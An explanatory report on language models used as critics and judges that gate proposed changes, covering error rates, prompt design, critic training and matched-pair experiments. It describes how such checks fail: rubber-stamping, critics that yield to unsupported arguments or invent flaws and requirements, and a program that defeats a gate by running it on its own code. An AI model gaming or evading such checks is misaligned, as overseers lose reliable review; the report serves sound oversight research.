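# Language models as falsifying critics: how semantic evaluation works and where it fails

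## What a falsifying critic does and how its errors are counted

A semantic eval uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to check whether a piece of work means and does what it should. The work may be a program, a mathematical argument, a research paper, or a change to another model's instructions. A falsifying critic is a language model that does this check under instructions to find evidence that the work is wrong. Some developers now run such a critic on every change an AI system proposes, before the change takes effect.

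Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a support agent, and someone proposes adding the rule "refund any amount under $50 without a manager's approval" to its instructions. The new instructions parse and pass all the shop's tests, in which the agent pays a $30 claim and sends a $70 claim to a manager. Then a customer with one $120 order claims $40 for a scratched lid, $40 for a missing cable and $40 for late delivery. Each claim is under $50, so the agent refunds the whole order without a manager seeing any of the claims.

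The parser and the tests are mechanical checks, meaning that fixed code produces the result and no argument can change it. A programmer could easily add a test that catches repeated claims every time, but only after somebody had thought of that fault. A semantic eval uses a model to identify possible faults. The model reads the rule, works out what it permits and compares this with what the shop wants.

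Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, also includes a refund case, which it grades with both code and a language model. Code checks that the ticket ends up resolved, that the refund went through and that the refund call asked for at most $100. (A per-call cap like this would pass each of the three $40 claims.) A language model checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome and relied on the refund policy. The guide recommends code where it is sufficient, because it is fast, cheap and reproducible, and a model where good answers take many forms.

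A mechanical check can give an indisputable result and still test the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the numbers in papers written by AI agents. A simple mechanical check, which tested whether a number appeared anywhere in the agent's output, accepted 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A stricter mechanical checker also tested whether the surrounding text pointed to the right source. It certified only about a quarter of the claims, but human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 it certified. A language model with the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

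"Semantic evaluation" has no settled meaning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, uses the term for grading by language models. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gives a model the "semantic checks" on an edited test task, such as whether the goal is still the same, and leaves file formats and test runs to code. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, makes the same division at the software company Salesforce and has models grade "semantic quality". Software Mansion's *Model evaluation*, a consultancy's course, lists "semantic similarity" as a type of metric, but similarity in meaning is a different thing. "Refund up to $50 per order" and "refund up to $50 per claim" are very similar, yet substituting one for the other would be an error. Computational linguists have also held contests in "semantic evaluation" since 2007 to test how well programs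 analyse the meaning of language.

### How a model grades work

The wider practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A judge is a language model that grades work with a score, a label or a preference. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) writes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where a program joins the work x to a context C, usually a prompt template, and the model's reply yields the evaluation E. The prompt normally contains the criteria, often as a rubric, which lists what to look for and how to grade it. In one prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model must give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

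A judge can also assess more than one piece of work at a time. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) separates pointwise judging, where the model assesses one candidate, from pairwise and listwise judging, where it compares two or more. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, two mottos for a friendly café, "Come get coffee." and "Your morning smile in a cup.", both pass when judged alone, and the judge picks the second only when it compares them directly. Comparison can be the weaker format for judging a proposed change. A judge may prefer new refund instructions to the old ones because customers wait less, but that preference does not establish that the new instructions are safe.

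Model judges became common because the alternatives were expensive or did not work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that human ratings cost money and labour, that rule-based programs are extremely hard to write for open-ended questions, and that older metrics, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, are ineffective on such questions. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models gave on 366 faulty student programs. Even Wahi, who argues against letting judges make the final decision, calls them "the only scalable option" for this kind of evaluation.

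### From judge to critic

A judge asked "is this good?" about the refund rule could reasonably say yes, because the rule is short and clear and saves managers time. A critic told to "show that this is false" has to produce a case in which the rule leads to something the shop forbids, whatever the rule's merits. A working brief needs more than that one sentence. Google's *Critic Agent* (2025) describes a product built on this idea, in which every change that the coding agent Jules proposes goes through "adversarial review" for subtle bugs and missed edge cases before the agent finishes.

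Rewording the question may achieve little if the critic lacks the facts. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) had two models from other vendors judge 46 false answers that AI agents had given after a tool described its results misleadingly. Asking "is it correct?" instead of "is it supported?" did not reduce the number of answers the models accepted. Supplying the missing facts alone helped somewhat. With both the facts and the new question, the models accepted none of the 46, though these were selected cases. Similarly, if the refund critic sees the new rule but not the shop's policy on unapproved refunds, it cannot determine that $120 is too much.

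### Claims and counterexamples

A critic needs a claim of the form "whenever the conditions H hold, the property P holds", because a claim like "the new rule is fine" is too vague to refute. For the refund rule, let H be that the agent follows its new instructions, all the requests concern one order, and no manager approves anything. Let P be that refunds on the order total less than $50. A counterexample is a case where H holds and P does not. The three $40 claims are a counterexample, since the agent follows its instructions at every step and the refunds total $120. If the agent paid a single $70 claim in breach of its instructions, that would not be a counterexample, because H fails. The fault would be in the agent, and the proposed change could still be sound.

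Whether the three claims refute anything depends on who decides what P is. If the shop meant only to limit single payments, they refute nothing. When nobody has written P down, the critic has to infer it, and it may infer a requirement that nobody has. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) lists inferring constraints that do not exist among the risks of having models review code.

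Mathematics has the strictest version of the definition. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, a 2026 test of language models on research-level conjectures, uses a reviewing model to audit proposed counterexamples. Its prompt allows three verdicts. A counterexample is verified if all the hypotheses hold and the conclusion rigorously fails, invalid if a hypothesis fails or the conclusion holds, and inconclusive otherwise. A flaw in the accompanying derivation does not by itself make the counterexample invalid. By that standard, a critic that wrongly added the three refunds up to $130 would still have found a valid counterexample.

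One verified counterexample refutes a claim. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the search may have missed a counterexample. A critic that tested the refund rule on forty single refund claims and never a repeated one would find nothing wrong with it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this asymmetry in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. An answer to a mathematical question counts as correct if no rival model can produce a checkable sign of error, such as a counterexample or a bad algebraic step, within a fixed budget. They acknowledge that a surviving answer may still be wrong, because it has been tested only with these critics, this verifier and this budget.

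A counterexample refutes a claim only if it is valid, so somebody must check it properly. Marro and colleagues require a verifier that never upholds an invalid counterexample, but in practice a panel of judge models votes first and people step in only when the panel disagrees. Finding no counterexample can also prove the claim if the search covers everything. If H allowed only 200 cases and the critic correctly checked them all, that would be a proof, but few real changes are that small.

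Such checks also have a mathematical limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, where a gate is a program that decides whether to accept a proposed change and must always stop and answer yes or no. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. A candidate can then run the gate on its own code, output 0 if the gate accepts it, and output 1 if the gate rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) The gate must therefore either accept a program that is no better or reject an improvement. The result also holds for gates that use randomness, even if they may err a third of the time. Such a gate does become possible when running time and the number of proposals are limited, but only for a score that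 respects those limits.

The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary changes such as the refund rule, whose behavior does not depend on the critic's output. Finding the critic's error rate on such changes requires counting its errors.

### Counting the errors

Work is either sound or faulty, and a critic either accepts or rejects it.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound work** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
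| **Faulty work** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty work that the critic accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that calls every response correct. This judge has a false rejection rate of 0% and a false acceptance rate of 100%, and it gives every system a perfect score, however bad the system is. A critic that rejects everything has the opposite rates.

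Rubber-stamping means approving work without checking it, which produces a high false acceptance rate. Overall accuracy can hide this. Jain's group had 14 models judge feedback on student programs against expert labels. Most of the models wrongly rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback but accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with error rates of exactly 4% and 75% would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that approved everything.

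A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping because the work may be good, so the rate needs a comparison. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compared a judge with human consensus on 200 answers to questions about videos. When most of the worked examples in its prompt were labelled "yes", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers, against 56.5% for the human consensus. When the examples leaned towards "no", its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the consensus. The paper treats such gaps as a measure of leniency, not accuracy. This is right, because a judge can match the human rate while accepting wrong answers and rejecting as many right ones. A high false acceptance rate also does not prove that a critic failed to check the work, since it may have read everything carefully and missed the fault.

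Some critics may also decline to decide. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" to discourage invented answers, and the gate then needs a rule for those cases. Blocking them all can mean rejecting sound claims. Among the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict checker did not certify, annotators could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so a gate that treated "not verified" as "false" would have rejected mostly sound claims.

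Both error rates also depend on a reference label, the answer that researchers treat as true when they measure a critic. If the label is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as an error. Jin and Chen's labels come from how they built the test, with a correct and a buggy program for each task. Elsewhere the labels are opinions. In Wahi's code-quality suite, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the other 39. In the contract suites, human reviewers supplied the labels, but the software that loaded them flipped some of the decisions.

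Studies disagree on which class to call "positive". Jin and Chen use it for code that meets its requirement, so a false positive is faulty code that the model accepted. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests models that check legal citations, uses it for a bad citation, so a false positive is a good citation that the model rejected. This report therefore uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" in place of each study's own terms.

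| Study | What "positive" means | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | code meets the requirement | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Jain and colleagues | feedback is valid | 1 − true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Lee and colleagues | response is correct | 1 − specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| *Is this Citation on Point?* | citation is wrong | 1 − recall | false positive rate |

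On the hardest bad citations in court opinions, for instance, the models' recall of 36.5–60.6% becomes a false acceptance of 39.4–63.5%.

Some reported error rates cannot be converted into the share of faulty work that a critic accepts. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports a "false negative rate" of 7.9% for a system with several critics, because errors got past all of them in 41 of 522 sessions. Some of those 522 sessions had no error to catch, so the share of faulty work that got through must be at least 7.9% and could be far higher. The study gives no figure for false rejection because nobody recorded whether the work was sound before the critics asked for changes.

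## How to instruct or train a critic to refute a change

To reduce these errors, a developer can give the critic better instructions or train a model for the job. The instructions have to state the claims the critic should try to refute, supply the relevant facts, define what counts as evidence, limit the verdicts the critic can give, ask for reasons before the verdict, and specify what happens after a rejection.

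### Claims and context

A rule that refused every refund would satisfy the claim that unapproved refunds on one order total less than $50. The refund rule therefore needs a second claim that covers the purpose of the change, which is that a customer with one valid request under $50 gets the money without waiting for a manager.

The claims a critic checks should come from the original request. An author who has misread the request will write claims that fit the misreading, and the work can then pass even a careful check. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a study of AI code review, puts the original request word for word into every reviewer's prompt.

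A critic may need to see a lot of material beyond the changed lines to judge a code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI built for its engineers and customers. The paper compares a model that saw only the changed lines with one that could also read the whole repository and run code. The second model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

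The author's argument for the change may contain a false step that leads the critic to the fault, but it may also persuade the critic to accept a faulty change. In one prompt, Qiu and Gill instruct reviewers to work out what a correct solution would do before they read the proposed one, although the results do not show how much that instruction helps. A cautious design gives the critic the claims, the policy and the new instructions, but leaves out the author's reasons. This is impossible when the argument is itself the work, as with a mathematical proof.

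### Evidence, verdicts and reasons

Evidence against the refund rule consists of requests that a customer could make, the instruction the agent follows for each, and the amount it pays. Evidence against a program is usually an input that produces a wrong output. Other people can check objections like these, unlike a vague one such as "Customers may abuse this."

The brief should also say how serious a fault must be to justify rejection. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' verdicts on university-level proofs with those of mathematicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly rejected valid proofs 95 times. In 94 of them it was too strict, often because it treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

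A critic that can only approve or reject a change has to overstate or drop any doubt it can't prove. A third verdict, "undecided", lets it name the fact it would need to decide. An approval should say "no defect found in the cases tried", which is more accurate than "correct", and list those cases so that a developer can see what the critic didn't try.

A critic should give its reasons before its verdict. A language model generates each part of its answer from the text before it, so reasons that follow a verdict cannot change it. The next section gives the measured effect, which ought to be smaller for models that reason at length before they answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's report on its proof-writing model, uses a prompt that asks for the analysis first and the score last. The prompt also requires the checking model to explain why each step it doubted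 is right or wrong, which makes an approval as informative as a rejection.

### After a rejection

*Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic for Google's coding agent, Jules. The critic read each patch and its description in a single pass and flagged problems without fixing them. Examples include a patch that passes every test but fails on unseen inputs, and a change that silently drops a required field. Jules then revised the flagged patch, and the critic could review it again until it found nothing more to flag. The announcement gives no measurements.

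Google later added a second critic to Jules. When no person was going to check a plan, this critic reviewed it before Jules ran any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that task failure rates fell by 9.5% but does not give the rates. In October 2026 Google announced that it was closing Jules and merging it into its Antigravity platform, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026).

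Revising a change until the critic stops objecting has a weakness, because each new reading is another chance to miss a fault. Suppose a critic misses a certain fault 30% of the time, and the author keeps resubmitting the change without fixing the fault. If the readings were independent, the chance that at least one of three would miss it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The gate should keep every confirmed counterexample and test each new version against it, using a mechanical check where possible. It should also limit the number of rounds, after which a person decides.

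### A brief for the refund rule

Put together, these choices give a brief like this:

> You are checking a proposed change to the instructions of a shop's support agent. The change adds the rule "Refund any amount under $50 without a manager's approval." Try to show that at least one of these claims is false.
>
> Claim 1: If all requests concern one order, the agent follows its new instructions and no manager approves anything, then refunds on that order total less than $50.
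>
> Claim 2: A customer with one valid claim under $50 gets the refund without waiting for a manager.
>
> You have the agent's full instructions before and after the change, the shop's refund policy and a list of the actions the agent can take. Where the policy is clear, judge by it rather than by your own view of what a shop should want. You do not have the author's reasons for the change and do not need them.
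>
> A counterexample is a list of requests, in order, that a customer could make. For each request, quote the instruction that applies and say what the agent does. For Claim 1, keep a running total. The agent must obey its instructions at every step. Vary the amounts, the number of requests, their timing and the reasons the customer gives.
>
> Do not report matters of wording or tone, or a risk you cannot turn into such a list. It is normal for a claim to survive.
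>
> Write out your working first. Then give one verdict for each claim:
>
> - REFUTED, with the shortest counterexample you found.
> - NO DEFECT FOUND IN THE CASES TRIED, with a list of the cases.
> - UNDECIDED, with the missing fact that would settle it.

If someone confirms a counterexample, the gate would block the change and return it to the author with that counterexample. It would send "undecided" cases to a manager.

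A good objection would read: "Claim 1 is false. A customer asks for $40 for a scratched lid, and the agent pays under the new rule because $40 is under $50. The customer then asks for $40 for a missing cable on the same order, and the agent pays again under the same rule. The agent has now paid $80 without any manager's approval." The third $40 claim in the original story is unnecessary.

A worthless objection would read: "This rule is too generous. Dishonest customers could exploit it and cause significant losses, so the shop should consider stricter wording." This may be true, but it contains no request, quotes no instruction, and would apply just as well to a rule with a $5 limit.

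### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill tested a more elaborate arrangement with three roles. The author writes the code. The reviewer looks for bugs, then approves the code or asks for changes. The critic judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all three roles in separate calls.

The procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the reviewer and the critic exchange text for at most five rounds, until they agree on one review, and nobody may edit the code. In the outer loop, the author revises the code in response to that review, and a new inner loop starts on the new version. The code passes only if the reviewer finds no fault on the first reading and the critic agrees immediately.

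Qiu and Gill first compared six methods on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests that check whether a solution works. Fifty-seven of the 105 were hard.

| Method | Who checks the code | All 105 solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | nobody | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-Refine | the author | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Single reviewer | one separate reviewer | 77% | 36 of 57 |
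| Two reviewers | two, working separately | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | three reviewers, and a fourth model that combines their reviews | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | a reviewer and a critic | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Adversarial Review scored highest, but its lead over MARS is about five problems, and Qiu and Gill treat a difference of two as noise. It also allowed repeated rounds of review and editing, while the author edited the code only once in the single-reviewer setup. Some of the gain over a single reviewer may therefore come from the additional rounds and not from the critic.

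The second test measured the reviews themselves. SWE-PRBench contains 100 real pull requests, which are proposed code changes on the platform GitHub, along with the comments that human reviewers made on them. Another model, GPT-5.2, matched the AI's comments to the human ones. The score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the AI's comments that match a human comment, and recall is the share of human comments that the AI also made. With precision P and recall R,

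F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the AI makes five comments, the humans made three, and two match, then precision (P) is 0.4, recall (R) is 2/3, and F1 is 0.5. A reviewer that flags everything gets low precision, and one that flags only the one obvious bug gets low recall, so neither scores well.

Adversarial Review came last on this test, with an F1 of 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503. Qiu and Gill read individual cases to find out why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns, and the critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. GPT-5.2 marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the critic raised a real concern, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review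 omitted the bug.

Both cases ended in agreement without supporting evidence. Qiu and Gill therefore kept the roles but rewrote the prompts to give the critic three possible verdicts: agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the reported bug. The F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five scores.

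That is decent support for demanding evidence, but the new prompts had an advantage because Qiu and Gill wrote them after studying failures on this benchmark and then scored them on the same 100 pull requests. F1 here also measures overlap with human comments, so reporting a real bug that the humans missed lowers the AI's score.

In the third test, SWE-bench Verified, the task is to fix 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. Adversarial Review, still with the two-verdict prompts, fixed 376 of them, compared with 363 for MARS and 358 without review. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as working without review.

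Two of the 500 issues show how the critic can help and how it can do harm. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart's axes erased settings that hid some labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it, and the final patch removed the reset that erased the settings. In the astronomy library astropy, the issue asked for one new option when writing tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not dismiss the question. The author then added a reading function and deleted a setting that other code relied on, and the patch failed. A simple 24-line patch written without review had passed. If the brief states the conditions of each claim, the critic has grounds to reject an objection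 like this one, because it concerns a case outside those conditions.

### Telling a judge to be harsh

A much easier approach is to add a sentence telling the model to be strict. Overton, at the University of Idaho, tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. Four models had labelled texts as positive, neutral or negative and explained their answers. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, graded the explanations for a sample of 400 texts on nine criteria, each on a five-point scale. The ordinary prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations and warned against finding fault where there was none. The harsh prompt told the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminded it of this later, and had it check at the end that it had been harsh enough.

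Average coherence fell the most, from between 4.84 and 4.89 to between 3.63 and 4.50, depending on the model. No average on the other eight criteria fell by as much as 0.3, and relevance stayed at practically 5.00 for every model.

Overton welcomes the wider spread of scores, because the ordinary prompt had produced almost uniformly high ones. But no person graded the explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the harsh judge was more accurate. The coherence scores give some reason to doubt that it was. The biggest fall, from 4.86 to 3.63, was for explanations that gpt-oss-120b itself had written. This put gpt-oss-120b last, behind Gemma 3, which Overton had included as a weak model for comparison. Those explanations may really have been incoherent, or the judge may have scored them too harshly, as Overton suspects. A harsh tone can make a model complain more readily without making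 it check for other problems. A harsh critic of the refund rule, for example, might well call it reckless without ever trying two claims on one order.

### CriticGPT and the price of a long list

Training can change what a critic looks for as well as its tone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI critic built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the method still matters because it solved a basic problem. People find it hard to judge a criticism of code when they do not know what is wrong with the code.

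To train CriticGPT, paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse.

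CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did. The two results are connected because critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one.

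McAleese and colleagues turned this trade into a setting. For each piece of code their program produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique complains about, and λ sets how much length is worth. A higher λ gives longer lists with more real bugs and more invented ones. They did not know which value was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of λ, catching about as many bugs with fewer inventions. The code samples were short, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

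For the later OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues treat the choice as a question of cost. A finding is worth reporting when

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

is positive. Say a real fault in the refund rule would cost the shop $500, checking an objection costs $50 of a manager's time, and a false alarm does another $100 of damage by delaying a good change. An objection with a 60% chance of being right is worth 300 − 50 − 40 = $210. At 10% it is worth 50 − 50 − 90 = −$90, and the break-even point is 25%.

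OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite for checks used while training a code-writing model, where catching mistakes matters more and nobody has to read the false alarms. A gate that applies changes automatically is similar to these training checks in one respect, because no person will look at what it lets through. Copying the settings of a reviewer built for human readers could therefore make the gate too lenient.

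### Checking that the reported flaw exists

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason, and simple training rewards it for doing so. Shao and colleagues ran into this when they trained a model to check proofs. Experts had scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. If the expert score is s and the model's score is s′, the reward is

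R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This formula doesn't depend on the critic's reasons, so a refund critic trained this way would get full marks for rejecting the faulty rule even if it did so because of an imaginary spelling mistake.

Their remedy is a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the first model's analyses, and another model learned from those grades to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is a product,

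R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the grade for the analysis. The imaginary spelling mistake now earns nothing, because R_meta is 0. After this training the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied the quality grades as well as part of the reward, so some of the rise may reflect what that model likes.

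Shao and colleagues then used the second check to label new proofs without experts. They had each proof analysed several times for flaws, and counted a reported flaw only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on that score, and full marks if no analysis found a legitimate flaw. The remaining proofs were either discarded or sent to a person to label. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

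Kong and colleagues provide better evidence for rewarding a critic's reasons, because they compared its verdicts with expert labels. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model in stages and tested each stage on 94 held-out proofs.

| Stage | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Reward for sound reasons as well | 27.9% | 33.9% |
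| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly faulty | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| More sound proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Acceptance only if eight separate readings all accept | 15.0% | 20.6% |

Rewarding sound reasons reduced false acceptance by about five percentage points compared with rewarding the verdict alone, a difference of only a handful of proofs in a set of 94. The mix of training examples mattered more. Training on mostly faulty proofs biased the model toward rejection, and false rejection reached 43.2% until Kong and colleagues added repaired, correct proofs. The finished system beat GPT-5.5, which had 20.0% false acceptance and 36.8% false rejection on the same proofs. However, the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, which could have improved the system's results.

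The benchmark also shows how often a critic rejects a faulty proof for poor reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the faulty proofs among all 888, but that figure fell to 55.1% when the rejection also had to match the experts' account of what was wrong.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a system from Stanford that fully separates searching for flaws from checking them. A proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists every possible error. A validator sees the full problem and solution and classifies each error separately as not real, minor or substantial. One substantial error is enough to reject the work.

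The idea behind the split is that checking a named error is easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

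The validator judges each error several times, and the share of "substantial" answers estimates the probability p(e) that error e is fatal. The solution's rejection score is its largest p(e). Nie and colleagues then set a threshold so that the system rejects at most, say, 5% of sound solutions, and measure the share of faulty solutions it removes. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a count of votes from 16 model verdicts removed 38.4% of the faulty solutions at that limit. OSVerify removed 70.4%, and 89.6% after further training of the validator. On the research-level problems, the same three methods removed 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3%.

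These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. If a shop set its threshold on old refund rules, the critic could reject more than 5% of sound new ones. The system has also worked outside benchmarks, with stronger models. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after correction.

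Training the validator did not always help. On Hard2Verify, a third set of mathematical solutions, the share of faulty work removed fell from 84.7% to 83.2%. The untrained validator already confirmed about as many fatal errors as the proposer could find, and a validator can confirm only errors that the proposer has raised.

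## Experiments with matched correct and faulty work

Experiments on how critics err seem to contradict each other. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues reported that language models approve nearly all the feedback they check, including most of the wrong feedback. In March 2026, Jin and Chen reported that models reject a large share of correct programs. The first result is a reason to make critics stricter, and the second to make them more lenient.

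A good way to measure both errors is to have the critic separately judge a matched pair, a correct and a faulty version of the same item. For the refund rule, the faulty version would allow refunds under $50 per claim, and the correct version would allow them only while the total for the order stays under $50. A critic that gives both versions the same verdict has not found the fault, and rejecting both only shows that it is strict. Jin and Chen used matched pairs, as did two studies from November 2026. Jain's group used a mixed collection of valid and invalid feedback, which may differ in ways other than validity.

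### Judges that approve wrong feedback

Jain's group used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Language models acting as teaching assistants corrected each program and commented on the mistakes. Experts marked a comment invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it mentioned code that was not in the program. Fourteen models then judged the comments, with access to the assignment, the student's program, the assistant's corrected version and the test results.

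The judges typically recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy obscured this gap because only 453 of about 6,000 comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid ones (16.2%).

Combining the judges helped only a little, because they tended to miss the same comments. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each had missed 75% independently, all 14 would have missed the same comment only about 2% of the time.

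A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain's group therefore tried a minority veto, which marks a comment as invalid if at least four judges object. The veto caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid comments. However, it missed more than two-thirds of the invalid comments, and the group needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The group mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, and the veto was more useful for that. After the group repaired badly formatted answers, the veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. A regression did better still by using human labels to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error and correcting the judges' pass rates accordingly. With labels for five models' comments, its estimate for a sixth model was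 off by 1.2 points on average. But such a correction only estimates how many bad comments got through and doesn't identify them, so it cannot help a gate decide on a single proposed change.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen took 737 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty Python program, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. In one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they also asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

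GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs in MBPP, the largest of the three task sets, with the yes-or-no prompt and 87.9% with the third prompt. Nearly half of the reasons that the five models gave for false rejections were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would reveal it, and 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts but six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also added Java translations of some tasks and checked the labels in two stages. The first was an audit with stronger tests. The second, called adjudication, compared disputed programs with their written requirements. The false rejection rates were:

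| Models and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the audited labels, false rejection was 5.4 percentage points higher with the longer prompt than with the yes-or-no prompt (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag had decided in advance that a five-point change would justify switching prompts, and the result is too close to that threshold to settle whether to switch. False acceptance was 1.0% with the yes-or-no prompt and 0.8% with the longer one, so these models caught nearly every fault with either prompt.

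*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar imbalance in code for digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 matched pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A simulator confirmed that one module in each pair passes its tests and the other fails. The 12 models that reviewed the modules made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the false acceptances, and the other 11 models each accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

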